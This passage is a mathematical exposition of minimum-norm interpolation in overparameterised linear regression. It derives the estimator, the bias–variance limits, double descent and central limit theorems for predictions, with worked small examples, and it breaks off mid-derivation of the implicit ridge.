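# The distribution of predictions from minimum-norm interpolation in overparameterised linear regression

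## The estimator and its three sources of randomness

Linear regression predicts a number, the label, as a weighted sum of measured quantities, the features. In the classical case there are many more samples than features, and the fitted weights usually do not fit the training labels exactly. An overparameterised model has more features than training samples, and infinitely many weight vectors can fit every training label exactly, including the noise. Minimum-norm interpolation picks the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

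The minimum-norm fit can predict almost as well as the best possible linear rule, even though it fits noisy data exactly, which textbooks long presented as a standard example of overfitting. Under other conditions it predicts badly. Most of the theory concerns its average error, but a smaller and newer part concerns the whole distribution of its predictions, which is needed to put an error bar on a prediction. The usual way to compute error bars uses the training residuals, which are all zero here. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction*, count this among the main obstacles to statistical inference with more features than samples.

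### The shortest exact fit

Each of n training samples consists of an input x_i, a vector of p features with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and a label y_i = x_iᵀθ + ε_i. The vector θ holds the true coefficients. The noise ε_i has mean zero and variance σ² and does not depend on the inputs. Stacking the inputs as the rows of an n × p matrix X gives

y = Xθ + ε.

Write c = p/n, so that overparameterised means c > 1.

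Fitting the data exactly means solving Xb = y for b, a system of n equations in p unknowns. If the training inputs are linearly independent, as they almost surely are when, for example, the features have a Gaussian distribution with invertible Σ, a solution exists for any labels. Adding any vector v with Xv = 0 gives another solution, because v changes none of the training predictions. These vectors form the null space of X, which has dimension p − n. With 100 samples and 200 features, the exact fits form a 100-dimensional affine subspace. With one sample and two features, input (1, 1) and label 2, every b with b₁ + b₂ = 2 fits, including (2, 0) and (5, −3), and the solution with the smallest norm is (1, 1).

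For the general formula, look for an exact fit of the form Xᵀw, a combination of the training inputs. It has to satisfy XXᵀw = y. The n × n matrix XXᵀ is invertible when the inputs are independent, so w = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y and

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Every other exact fit is θ̂ + v for some nonzero v in the null space of X. Since θ̂ᵀv = wᵀXv = 0, θ̂ and v are orthogonal, and ‖θ̂ + v‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + ‖v‖² > ‖θ̂‖². So θ̂ is the unique exact fit with minimum norm. In the small case, XXᵀ = 2 and w = 1, which gives θ̂ = (1, 1) again.

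Ridge regression with a vanishing penalty and gradient descent started from zero both lead to θ̂. Ridge regression minimises (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + η‖b‖² for some penalty η > 0, and its solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nηI)⁻¹y. As η goes to zero, this becomes the formula for θ̂, which is why many papers call θ̂ the ridgeless estimator. Gradient descent on the squared error repeats the update b ← b + tXᵀ(y − Xb) with a small step size t. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give a short proof that it reaches θ̂ from b = 0 in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Every update adds a combination of training inputs, so b stays in their span. For a small enough step size, the updates converge to a least-squares solution, and θ̂ is the only one in that span. If b starts outside the span, its component orthogonal to the span never changes, and gradient descent converges to an exact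 fit with a larger norm.

Researchers study the estimator largely because of this kind of gradient-based training. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) states that first-order methods (those that use only gradients) often converge to minimum-norm solutions from a suitable starting point.

### Double descent and harmless overfitting

The peak in the estimator's test error was known long before it became a popular topic. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to a 1989 experiment by Vallet and colleagues, who trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data and found that test error peaked where the number of samples equalled the number of features. Opper and colleagues proved a version of this in 1990, and Duin showed the curve on real data in 2000, this time plotted against the number of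 features. As features are added, the error falls, climbs to a peak at p = n, where the model first fits the data exactly, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, named the pattern double descent, called the peak's location the interpolation threshold, and found the same shape in two-layer neural networks and random forests. They attribute the second descent to richer models containing exact fits of smaller norm. Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, gives an example without noise, fitting polynomials of rising degree by least squares to tanh(10x) sampled at 51 equally spaced points. The largest error passes 10⁷ at degree 50, then drops. Trefethen dates knowledge of the first half of that curve to 1901 and of the second to the 1970s, and asks whether anyone connected them before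 2019. To explain why statisticians missed the pattern, Belkin and colleagues point out that classical linear models use a small, fixed set of features, while richer methods almost always include regularisation, which flattens the peak. Belkin's later survey, *Fit without fear* (2021), adds that statisticians were reluctant to overfit.

In double descent, error falls past the threshold, but it doesn't necessarily become small. According to *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019), the question of when it does emerged at a Simons Institute programme in spring 2017, when experiments had shown deep networks fitting noisy image labels perfectly and still predicting fairly well. Bartlett and colleagues studied linear regression as perhaps the simplest place to look for the effect. They asked when θ̂ can fit all of the label noise without harming its predictions,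 and found that this requires many low-variance directions to absorb the noise. They called this benign overfitting, and *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) still uses the term for an interpolator that fits the noise yet performs about as well as the best linear rule.

### What a single prediction contains

Let x0 be a new input. Substituting y = Xθ + ε into the formula for θ̂ splits the prediction in two:

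x0ᵀθ̂ = x0ᵀPθ + aᵀε, with P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X and a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹Xx0.

The p × p matrix P is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the training inputs. It leaves any linear combination of those inputs unchanged and sends any vector orthogonal to them to zero. The first term, Pθ, is therefore the part of the true signal that lies in this span. The remainder, (I − P)θ, has no effect on any training label and cannot be recovered from the training data, so Shen and colleagues aim to estimate Pθ rather than θ.

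The vector a has one entry per training sample. Because the prediction also equals aᵀy, a_i is the weight that the prediction places on the i-th label, including that label's noise. The weights can be negative and need not add up to one. In the two-feature case, a is a single number, half the sum of the entries of x0. Suppose the true coefficients are (2, 0), so the training label is 2 + ε. At x0 = (1, 0) the true value is 2, while the prediction is 1 + ε/2, which contains half the signal and half the noise.

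If x0 is a training input x_i, then a has a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the prediction is y_i and its error is exactly ε_i. The average squared error at the training inputs, measured against the true regression function, is therefore about σ² for every p above n. This explains the observation in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) that double descent appears only in out-of-sample error, while in-sample error stays constant past the threshold.

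There the error is

x0ᵀθ̂ − x0ᵀθ = −x0ᵀ(I − P)θ + aᵀε.

The excess risk R is the average of its square over new inputs x0 and label noise ε, with the training inputs X given. The word "excess" is there because the new label has noise of its own, which no model can predict, so the expected squared error against that label is R + σ². The noise ε has mean zero and does not depend on x0, so the cross term averages out and R = B + V, where

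B = θᵀ(I − P)Σ(I − P)θ,

V = σ² E[‖a‖² | X] = σ² tr(Σ Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²X).

B is the squared error that would remain if the labels had no noise, and V is the error that the noise adds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the model fits noise only inside the span of the training inputs, while B is the size of the part of θ outside that span. When there are fewer features than samples and the columns are independent, P is the identity and B is zero.

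Papers define risk slightly differently, and the difference matters when studying a distribution. Hastie and colleagues average over ε, as above. Bartlett and colleagues define excess risk for one trained model, (θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ), which depends on the particular noise in the training labels. Averaging this quantity over that noise gives R.

### Three things that can vary

The prediction x0ᵀθ̂ depends on three random quantities: the label noise ε, the new test point x0 and the training inputs X. Its distribution is defined only once we specify which of these are held fixed.

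As a running example, suppose the features are isotropic (uncorrelated with equal variance, Σ = I), with p = 2n, ‖θ‖² = 1 and σ² = 1. Three simulations with Gaussian features, n = 100 and p = 200 would show the difference.

The first source of randomness is the noise in the labels. If we redraw it a thousand times, keeping the same 100 training inputs and test point, P and a stay fixed, so the thousand predictions scatter around x0ᵀPθ with variance σ²‖a‖². If the noise is Gaussian, their distribution is exactly Gaussian. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) uses this fact in one of its proofs. The mean prediction generally differs from the true value x0ᵀθ, and redrawing the noise more times does not remove the difference.

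In the second simulation, we train the model once and then draw a thousand new inputs. Because θ̂ is now fixed, the error (θ̂ − θ)ᵀx0 varies only with x0, as it does for someone using a single trained model. The errors centre on zero because the features have mean zero, and their mean square is the excess risk as Bartlett and colleagues define it.

The third source of randomness is the training set. The test point x0 stays fixed, and each run draws new training inputs and noise, so P changes from run to run. Because isotropic Gaussian features have no preferred direction, the average of P over training sets is (n/p)I. Here 100 random inputs span half of the 200 dimensions, so the predictions shrink by half on average and centre on x0ᵀθ/2.

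So the same estimator, with the same θ and σ², produces three histograms with different centres and, in general, different widths. The published theorems also describe different distributions. Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, describe the law of θ̂ when the training inputs and the label noise both vary, as in the third simulation. They compare θ̂ with a simpler random vector through Lipschitz functions, whose values never change by more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Li, Xie and Wang (2020), in *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, prove a Gaussian limit for the risk R. For fixed θ, R is an average over x0 and ε, so it varies only with the training inputs, and its fluctuations shrink as the data set grows. The scatter of a single prediction in the running example does not shrink, but this does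 not contradict their result, because a prediction and the risk are different random quantities.

### Limits in which n and p grow together

Most of these theorems are about limits. A sequence of random numbers Z_n converges in distribution to Z if the probability that Z_n ≤ t tends to the probability that Z ≤ t at every t where the limiting probability has no jump. The individual draws need not converge. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms, none of them large compared with the total, converges in distribution to a Gaussian once it has been centred and divided by its standard deviation. The noise term aᵀε is a sum of the independent terms a_iε_i, but one of them can dominate. At a training input, one weight equals one and the rest are zero, so the error has the same distribution as the noise, Gaussian or not.

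The theory works in the proportional regime, in which n and p both go to infinity while p/n tends to a fixed number c. The classical limit, which keeps p fixed while n grows, can't describe the overparameterised case because n eventually exceeds p. With p fixed, the sample covariance XᵀX/n converges to Σ, and the randomness in the sampled inputs averages out. In the proportional regime this doesn't happen. In the running example, every eigenvalue of Σ = I is one, but XᵀX/n has rank n = p/2, so half of its eigenvalues are zero however large n is. The risk still converges, with B tending to 1/2 and V to 1.

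Notation varies between papers. Hastie and colleagues write γ for the ratio c. Han and Xu write m for the number of samples and n for the number of features. Their ratio φ = m/n is 1/c, so the running example has φ = 1/2.

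## Label noise: the distribution of a prediction when the inputs are fixed

When the training inputs X and the new input x0 are fixed and only the labels vary, a setting statisticians call a fixed design, the distribution of a prediction has a simple form. This setting suits experiments in which someone chose the inputs, and analyses that assume little about how the inputs arose. Lei, Bickel and El Karoui (2016), in *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates*, argue that avoiding unrealistic assumptions generally requires conditioning on the inputs. They expect treating the inputs as random to give wider, more conservative intervals, because it adds another source of variation.

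### An exact normal law for Gaussian noise

With X and x0 fixed, the only random part of the prediction x0ᵀPθ + aᵀε is the weighted sum aᵀε. If the noise terms are independent Gaussians, so is their sum, and

x0ᵀθ̂ ~ N(x0ᵀPθ, σ²‖a‖²).

This result is exact for any sample size n, any p ≥ n, and any linearly independent training inputs.

Substituting a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹Xx0 gives another form of the variance:

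σ²‖a‖² = σ² x0ᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²Xx0 = σ² x0ᵀ(XᵀX)⁺x0.

The superscript ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of a matrix and leaves the zero ones at zero. Least squares with fewer features than samples has the same variance formula, with an ordinary inverse in place of the pseudoinverse. Crossing the interpolation threshold therefore changes the mean of the prediction but not the form of its variance.

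The singular values s_1, …, s_n of X show where the variance comes from. If v_r is the unit vector in feature space that belongs to s_r, then

‖a‖² = Σ_r (v_rᵀx0)²/s_r².

A direction in which the training inputs barely vary has a small s_r and contributes a lot to the variance. For random inputs with p close to n, the smallest singular value is close to zero, which is why the variance peaks there. Directions outside the span of the training inputs contribute nothing, so if x0 is orthogonal to every training input, the prediction is always zero, whatever the true value is. For typical new inputs, Hastie and colleagues give the large-sample limit of the average of ‖a‖². In the running example this limit is 1, so the noise in a typical prediction has about the same variance as the noise in a single label.

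Ridge regression with penalty η replaces 1/s_r² by s_r²/(s_r² + nη)². Bühlmann (2012), in *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models*, uses this to show that, for a given data set, the variances of the ridge coefficients stay finite as the penalty goes to zero, but adds that this implies nothing about what happens as n and p grow.

The same reasoning covers several predictions at once. The whole vector θ̂ has a Gaussian distribution with mean Pθ and covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁺. Predictions at two inputs x0 and x0′, with weight vectors a and a′, are jointly Gaussian with covariance

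σ² x0ᵀ(XᵀX)⁺x0′ = σ² aᵀa′.

The predictions at two test points are independent if their weight vectors are orthogonal. All predictions depend linearly on the same n noise terms, so the covariance matrix of more than n predictions is always singular.

### Two samples and three features

Let the training inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and let the new input be x0 = (1, 1, 0). Then XXᵀ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Its inverse has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 off it. Both training inputs have inner product 1 with x0, so Xx0 = (1, 1) and

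a = (1/3, 1/3).

The prediction is a third of the sum of the two labels, and its variance is σ²(1/9 + 1/9) = 2σ²/9. The labels have means θ1 + θ3 and θ2 + θ3, so the mean prediction is (θ1 + θ2 + 2θ3)/3. The true value is θ1 + θ2. The mean prediction minus the true value is −(2/3)(θ1 + θ2 − θ3), which is zero only if θ3 = θ1 + θ2. The vector (1, 1, −1) spans the null space of X, and θ1 + θ2 − θ3 is proportional to the component of θ along it. The two labels carry no information about that component.

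With θ = (1, 1, 0) and σ = 1, the true value is 2, while the predictions have mean x0ᵀPθ = 2/3 and standard deviation 0.47. Someone who knew σ could compute the interval of ±1.96 standard deviations around the prediction exactly. This interval contains x0ᵀPθ in 95% of repetitions, but the true value in only about 19%.

The predictions at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are the estimated coefficients θ̂1 and θ̂2, with weights (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Each has variance 5σ²/9, and their covariance is −4σ²/9. The prediction at (1, 1, 0) is θ̂1 + θ̂2, so its variance is 5σ²/9 + 5σ²/9 − 8σ²/9 = 2σ²/9, as before.

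### The centre of the distribution

The normal distribution of θ̂ is centred at Pθ, which can be quite different from θ. *Estimation in high-dimensional linear models with deterministic design matrices* (2012) treats Pθ as the parameter that ridge regression estimates when p exceeds n. It points out that Pθ is never longer than θ, and that it may have no zero entries even if θ has many. In the case above, θ = (1, 0, 0) has the projection (2/3, −1/3, 1/3).

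Shen and colleagues prove, in a version of the Gauss–Markov theorem, that the minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest covariance among linear unbiased estimators of the projection Pθ. When the training inputs are linearly independent, it is the only such estimator, because a linear estimator bᵀy is unbiased for x0ᵀPθ at every θ only if Xᵀb = Px0, and the only solution is b = a.

Getting from Pθ to θ needs an assumption about θ. For the coefficient θ_j, Bühlmann writes the projection bias as

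(P_jj − 1)θ_j + Σ_{k≠j} P_jk θ_k.

The sum can give θ̂_j a nonzero mean even when θ_j = 0. Bühlmann estimates the sum by plugging in a lasso fit (regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients exactly to zero) and subtracts the estimate from θ̂_j. The lasso fit is accurate enough only if few coefficients of θ are nonzero and the inputs are not too collinear. Even then some error remains, so the p-values account for an upper bound on it instead of relying on a normal distribution alone. The review *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) covers the same method and calls the bias from the ridge penalty minor and the bias from the projection major.

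A small variance therefore does not imply accuracy here. Bühlmann finds that θ̂_j usually approaches its projected target much faster than the standard 1/√n rate, because the projected coefficients are themselves small. For example, with isotropic Gaussian features, the variance of θ̂_j, averaged over training inputs, is σ²n/(p(p − n − 1)). When p is much larger than n, the standard deviation is about σ√n/p. But P_jj averages n/p, so θ̂_j also contains only that fraction of θ_j. Dividing by n/p to undo this shrinkage raises the standard deviation to about σ/√n.

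### Noise that is not Gaussian

The mean x0ᵀPθ and the variance σ²‖a‖² need only independent noise terms with mean zero and variance σ². The normal shape needs more. Suppose each noise term is +σ or −σ with equal probability. In the case with two samples, the noise in the prediction is then −2σ/3, 0 or 2σ/3, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With many samples the sum can still be close to normal, provided no single label has too much weight. The precise condition is

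max_i |a_i| / ‖a‖ → 0.

For weighted sums of identically distributed noise, the Lindeberg condition becomes the requirement that the largest ratio |a_i|/‖a‖ tends to zero. Lindeberg's central limit theorem requires that, for every fixed δ > 0, terms larger than δ times the total standard deviation contribute a vanishing share of the variance. The term a_iε_i exceeds δσ‖a‖ in absolute value only when |ε_i| exceeds δσ‖a‖/|a_i|. If the largest ratio tends to zero, this threshold goes to infinity uniformly in i, so the part of the variance of ε_i from values beyond it tends to zero, because σ² is finite.

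The condition is also necessary unless the noise is Gaussian. Lecture notes by Breheny state Feller's converse to Lindeberg's theorem, which applies when no one term dominates the sum, meaning here that the largest a_i²/‖a‖² vanishes. If it does not vanish, then along some subsequence the sum behaves like a fixed multiple of one noise term plus something independent of it. By a theorem of Cramér, a sum of two independent variables is Gaussian only if both are, so a Gaussian limit would force the noise to be Gaussian. Eicker's 1963 paper *Central Limit Theorems for Families of Sequences of Random Variables* gives necessary and sufficient conditions on the weights for noise terms whose distributions may differ from sample to sample.

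In regression the condition is usually associated with Huber's *Robust Regression* (1973), which let the number of features grow with the number of samples. As Lei and colleagues restate the result, least squares with p < n is asymptotically normal in every direction only if the largest diagonal entry of the hat matrix H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ tends to zero. The weights at x0 are w = X(XᵀX)⁻¹x0. They satisfy |w_i| ≤ √H_ii ‖w‖, with equality at x0 = x_i, so √H_ii is the largest value that |w_i|/‖w‖ can take at any input.

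The diagonal entries of H sum to p, so the largest is at least p/n. In the proportional regime this bound does not vanish, so normality in every direction fails even below the interpolation threshold. Lei and colleagues therefore study one coefficient at a time. For the minimum-norm interpolator, the hat matrix is the identity, so every diagonal entry equals 1, the largest possible value. Huber's condition fails, and normality has to be checked separately for each x0.

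For finite samples, Lei and colleagues use the Berry–Esseen inequality. It bounds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions of the prediction and a normal distribution with the same mean and variance by a universal constant times (E|ε_i|³/σ³) · max_i |a_i|/‖a‖. The ratio max_i |a_i|/‖a‖ is at least 1/√n, because the n squared weights add up to ‖a‖². With two samples it is at least 0.71, so the bound is useless there, and the three-valued distribution above is indeed not normal.

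### Gaussian features spread the weights

For Gaussian features the condition holds with high probability, and a symmetry argument proves it without any calculation of ‖a‖. Let Q be an n × n rotation, which mixes samples with one another. Each column of X is a vector of n independent Gaussians with equal variance, so QX has the same distribution as X. Replacing X by QX changes the weights to

(QXXᵀQᵀ)⁻¹QXx0 = Q(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xx0 = Qa.

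So a and Qa have the same distribution for every rotation Q, which means a/‖a‖ is uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in n dimensions. It has the same distribution as g/‖g‖, where g is a vector of n independent standard Gaussians. The largest entry of g in absolute value is about √(2 log n) and ‖g‖ is about √n, so the ratio max_i |a_i|/‖a‖ shrinks roughly like √(2 log n / n). It is typically about 0.27 for n = 100 and 0.04 for n = 10,000.

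The argument works for any covariance Σ, any p ≥ n, and any nonzero x0 chosen independently of the training inputs. It holds even at the interpolation threshold, where ‖a‖ and the variance of the predictions are very large. Given the inputs, the predictions there are still close to normally distributed when n is large.

### Where one label dominates

The condition fails at a training input because all the weight falls on one label. If the noise is ±σ, the prediction there takes only two values, however large n is.

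Nearby inputs inherit the problem, and how near they have to be depends on the dimension. The weights are linear in x0, so at x0 = x_i + δ they equal the weights at x_i plus those at δ. The latter have length at most ‖δ‖/s_n, where s_n is the smallest singular value of X. With Gaussian features in the running example, s_n grows like (√2 − 1)√n, so a displacement of fixed length makes no difference in the limit. But typical inputs are about √(2p) apart, and a "nearby" input can be quite far away by everyday standards. Take x0 = ρx_1 + √(1 − ρ²) w, where w is a fresh input and ρ is between 0 and 1. This x0 has the same distribution as any other input, except that it has correlation ρ with x_1. In the running example the noise in its prediction behaves like

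ρε_1 + √(1 − ρ²) · N(0, σ²).

The variance is σ² for every ρ, and the first label contributes a fraction ρ² of it. With noise of ±σ, the distribution has two peaks once ρ exceeds about 0.71, which the variance alone does not show.

Sparse inputs can also concentrate the weights. Lei and colleagues give a counterexample for p < n in which each sample belongs to one group and each feature indicates one group. Each coefficient averages the noise of the few samples in its group, so its distribution doesn't become normal. The corresponding case for an interpolator has orthogonal training inputs, where a_i = x_iᵀx0/‖x_i‖². If x0 overlaps equally with k of them and not with the rest, the prediction depends on k labels and the ratio is 1/√k, however many other samples there are.

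The normal limit can fail for an interpolator when the training inputs have very unequal lengths, a problem that least squares with p < n does not have. Lei and colleagues consider inputs x_i = ζ_i z_i, where z_i is Gaussian and ζ_i is a random scale, and their theory for p < n covers normally distributed ζ_i. When p < n, samples with tiny inputs hardly affect the fit, but an interpolator has to fit them exactly. Its weight on label i is b_i/ζ_i, where b_i is the weight it would have if all scales were one. If the ζ_i are normal, these weights are proportional to ratios of independent Gaussians, which have a Cauchy distribution. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that the largest squared weight remains a non-vanishing share of ‖a‖², and ‖a‖² itself grows without bound.

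### Ridge regression with a fixed penalty

Real features are rarely Gaussian, and the rotation argument doesn't work without that assumption. The closest general theorem is for ridge regression. In *Central limit theorems for high-dimensional ridge regression under uniform subsampling* (posted in October 2026), Lam, Dörnemann and Dette study it with a fixed penalty η > 0 in the proportional regime. Their results allow fits to a random subset of the samples, with the full sample as a special case. They write κ for p/n and τ for the penalty.

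They assume that:

- each input is Σ^{1/2}z, where z has independent entries with mean zero, variance one and bounded eighth moments;
- Σ has bounded eigenvalues whose distribution converges, but is otherwise general;
- the noise terms are independent of the inputs and identically distributed, with bounded fourth moments;
- either the smallest eigenvalue of Σ stays away from zero, or x0 has bounded length and x0ᵀΣx0 stays away from zero.

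The moment condition is mild compared with earlier work. Lam and colleagues cite Han and Xu, who require sub-Gaussian features, meaning features whose tails decay at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The vector x0 can be any nonrandom sequence of directions of this kind, which Lam and colleagues call a linear contrast.

Write S = XᵀX/n and θ̂_η for the ridge estimate. The theorem states that x0ᵀθ̂_η, centred at

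x0ᵀ(I − η(S + ηI)⁻¹)θ

and divided by the square root of

(σ²/n) x0ᵀ[(S + ηI)⁻¹ − η(S + ηI)⁻²]x0,

converges to a standard normal distribution. Both expressions contain S, so they depend on the inputs actually observed. The variance is just the variance of the ridge prediction given those inputs. The centre also contains the unknown θ, and for a general Σ it isn't a simple multiple of x0ᵀθ.

With isotropic features, Lam and colleagues obtain a centre that is a simple multiple of x0ᵀθ, but only under the extra assumption that ‖θ‖ tends to zero. They need this assumption because the centre depends on the training inputs. Over repeated training sets, it fluctuates around the multiple of x0ᵀθ by an amount of order ‖x0‖‖θ‖/√n. The noise term has standard deviation of order σ‖x0‖/√n, so the fluctuation is negligible only if ‖θ‖ is small compared with σ. In the running example ‖θ‖ = 1, and the fluctuation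 is not negligible.

### The step to zero penalty

The theorem does not cover the minimum-norm interpolator, because it keeps η fixed as n goes to infinity and the error bounds in its proof grow like 1/η⁴. Letting η go to zero in its formulas still gives the right centre, x0ᵀPθ, and the right variance, σ²x0ᵀ(XᵀX)⁺x0.

The proof checks that the weights spread out by removing one sample at a time. Let R_i be the inverse of S + ηI computed without sample i. The ridge weight on label i is

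(1/n) x0ᵀR_ix_i / (1 + x_iᵀR_ix_i/n).

Lam and colleagues drop the denominator, which is at least one, and bound R_i by 1/η. As η goes to zero with p > n, the numerator grows like 1/η, so the bound becomes useless. But the denominator grows at the same rate. Keeping it gives a finite limit,

a_i = x0ᵀr_i / ‖r_i‖²,

where r_i is the part of x_i orthogonal to all the other training inputs. A result of Shen and colleagues leads to the same formula. They show that the interpolator fitted without sample i is the projection of θ̂ onto the span of the other inputs. Adding sample i therefore moves the estimate along r_i, just far enough to fit y_i. In the case with two samples, r_1 = (1, −1/2, 1/2), and a_1 = (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3, as before.

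This formula is enough for a central limit theorem at zero penalty, under somewhat stronger conditions on Σ and p/n. Keep the moment assumptions on the features, let p/n tend to c > 1, and let the smallest eigenvalue of Σ stay away from zero. Choose x0 independently of the training inputs. The argument then has three steps:

1. The vector x_i is independent of the other inputs, so ‖r_i‖² is close to its conditional mean, which is at least a constant times p − n. Bounded eighth moments make this true for all n samples at once, and so every denominator is of order n.
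2. The numerator x0ᵀr_i has a fourth moment of order at most ‖x0‖⁴. The sum of the a_i⁴ is therefore of order at most ‖x0‖⁴/n³.
3. From the singular values, ‖a‖² ≥ ‖Xx0‖²/s_1⁴, where s_1 is the largest. Here ‖Xx0‖² is of order n‖x0‖² and s_1² is of order n, so ‖a‖⁴ is at least of order ‖x0‖⁴/n².

The ratio Σ_i a_i⁴/‖a‖⁴ is then at most of order 1/n. Since (max_i |a_i|/‖a‖)⁴ is no larger than this ratio, max_i |a_i|/‖a‖ tends to zero. Given the inputs, the prediction is therefore asymptotically normal with mean x0ᵀPθ and variance σ²‖a‖², the same as for Gaussian noise. This requires only that the noise have finite variance, and it holds for any θ.

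The first step breaks down if p/n tends to 1, because the part of x_i orthogonal to the other inputs can become very small. It can also break down if most eigenvalues of Σ tend to zero. The rotation argument covers both cases for Gaussian features. For other features, proving normality in these cases requires a finer bound on ‖r_i‖².

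## The limiting bias and variance

For fixed training inputs, the excess risk R = B + V depends on those inputs. In the proportional regime, B and V approach limits that depend only on c, σ², θ and the eigenvalues of Σ.

### Isotropic features

When Σ = I, B is the squared length of the part of θ outside the span of the training inputs:

B = ‖θ‖² − θᵀPθ.

For Gaussian features the average of P over training sets is (n/p)I, so

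E[B] = (1 − n/p)‖θ‖².

Adding features at fixed n lowers the share n/p of the signal that the inputs capture, so B rises towards ‖θ‖².

The variance depends on the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, which are the squared singular values s_r²:

V = σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) = σ² Σ_r 1/s_r².

The eigenvalues average p. If they all equalled p, V would be σ²n/p. In the proportional regime they spread over a range from about (√p − √n)² to (√p + √n)², or 17 to 583 when n = 100 and p = 200. The small eigenvalues dominate the sum of inverses and make V larger than σ²n/p.

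To find the average exactly, recall r_i, the part of x_i orthogonal to the other training inputs. The i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is 1/‖r_i‖². The other n − 1 inputs take up n − 1 dimensions, so for Gaussian features ‖r_i‖² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared independent standard Gaussians. The mean of its inverse is 1/(p − n − 1), and therefore

E[V] = σ²n/(p − n − 1), for p > n + 1.

In the limit,

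B → (1 − 1/c)‖θ‖² and V → σ²/(c − 1).

Hastie and colleagues prove that both limits hold almost surely, and for more than Gaussian features. They need independent features with mean zero and variance one, together with either uniform bounds on all moments or identical distributions with slightly more than four finite moments. They also give the limit of the average squared norm of the estimate, ‖θ‖²/c + σ²/(c − 1). For ‖θ‖² = σ² = 1 the limits are:

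| c = p/n | B | V | R | average ‖θ̂‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.09 | 10.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.21 |

V grows without bound as c falls to 1. Below the threshold, B is zero and V tends to σ²c/(1 − c), which also grows without bound as c rises to 1, so there is a peak at p = n. With isotropic features, V is the same at c and 1/c, so it equals σ² at both p = 2n and p = n/2.

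The peak comes from short vectors r_i, along which the estimate has to move a long way to fit a label. Beyond the peak, V and the norm of the estimate both fall, which is consistent with Belkin and colleagues' explanation of the second descent.

Only noise produces this peak. B tends to zero at the threshold, so a model that contains every relevant feature and is trained on noiseless labels has no peak.

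### Comparison with predicting zero

A model that always predicts zero has excess risk θᵀΣθ, which is ‖θ‖² here. The interpolator's risk differs from this by

R − ‖θ‖² = σ²/(c − 1) − ‖θ‖²/c.

If ‖θ‖² = σ², the interpolator's risk exceeds the risk of ignoring the data by σ²/(c(c − 1)), which is positive for every c > 1. So in the running example the interpolator, with risk 1.5, does worse than ignoring the data, and it would do worse with any number of features above n.

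Let S = ‖θ‖²/σ² be the signal-to-noise ratio. For S ≤ 1 the risk falls steadily towards ‖θ‖² from above as c grows. For S > 1 the interpolator beats zero once c exceeds S/(S − 1), and Hastie and colleagues locate its minimum at

c = √S/(√S − 1),

where the risk works out to σ²(2√S − 1). With ‖θ‖² = 4 and σ² = 1, the interpolator beats zero for c above 4/3 and is best at c = 2. There B = 2 and V = 1, so the risk is 3 instead of 4.

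Ordinary least squares with p below 0.75n has a lower risk still. That comparison favours small models, because the curve holds ‖θ‖² fixed as p changes and assumes that models of every size contain all the relevant features. Hastie and colleagues therefore also study a model that sees only some of the features. If the features are independent, the missing ones affect the fit like extra label noise. If the total squared signal is r² and the observed features carry a share q of it, the limits above apply with ‖θ‖² replaced by qr² and σ² by σ² + (1 − q)r². The missing signal also adds an irreducible error of (1 − q)r².

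Missing features act as noise, so adding features now removes noise as well as enlarging the model, and the best model can be overparameterised. For example, if r² = 5, σ² = 1 and the missing share of the signal is (1 + c)^(−1.5), the formulas of Hastie and colleagues give a minimum risk of about 4.93 below the threshold and about 4.33 above it, at c = 3.5. Missing features also cause a peak at p = n when the labels are noiseless. Trefethen's polynomial fits to tanh(10x) have such a peak because no polynomial represents that function exactly.

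### The implicit ridge

Real features are usually correlated and have unequal variances. The limiting bias and variance then depend on a single number κ, which we derive by again working out how far a training input is from the span of the others. The following argument is heuristic and assumes Gaussian features.

Use the eigenvectors of Σ as coordinates, so that θ_j is the coefficient along the direction with variance λ_j. Column j of X is then √λ_j g_j, where g_j is a vector of n independent standard Gaussians, and

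K = XXᵀ = Σ_j λ_j g_j g_jᵀ.

1. The input x_i is independent of the other inputs, and ‖r_i‖² adds up contributions from many directions. For large n it is therefore close to its mean, which is the same for every i. Call this mean nκ. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are 1/‖r_i‖², so tr(K⁻¹) ≈ n/(nκ) = 1/κ.
2. The diagonal entries of P are P_jj = λ_j g_jᵀK⁻¹g_j. Let K_j be K without the j-th term. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after adding one such term, gives g_jᵀK⁻¹g_j = u_j/(1 + λ_j u_j) with u_j = g_jᵀK_j⁻¹g_j. Since g_j is independent of K_j, u_j is close to tr(K_j⁻¹). Dropping one direction out of many barely changes the trace, so u_j ≈ 1/κ and P_jj ≈ λ_j/(λ_j + κ).
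3. P projects onto n dimensions, so its diagonal entries add up to n:

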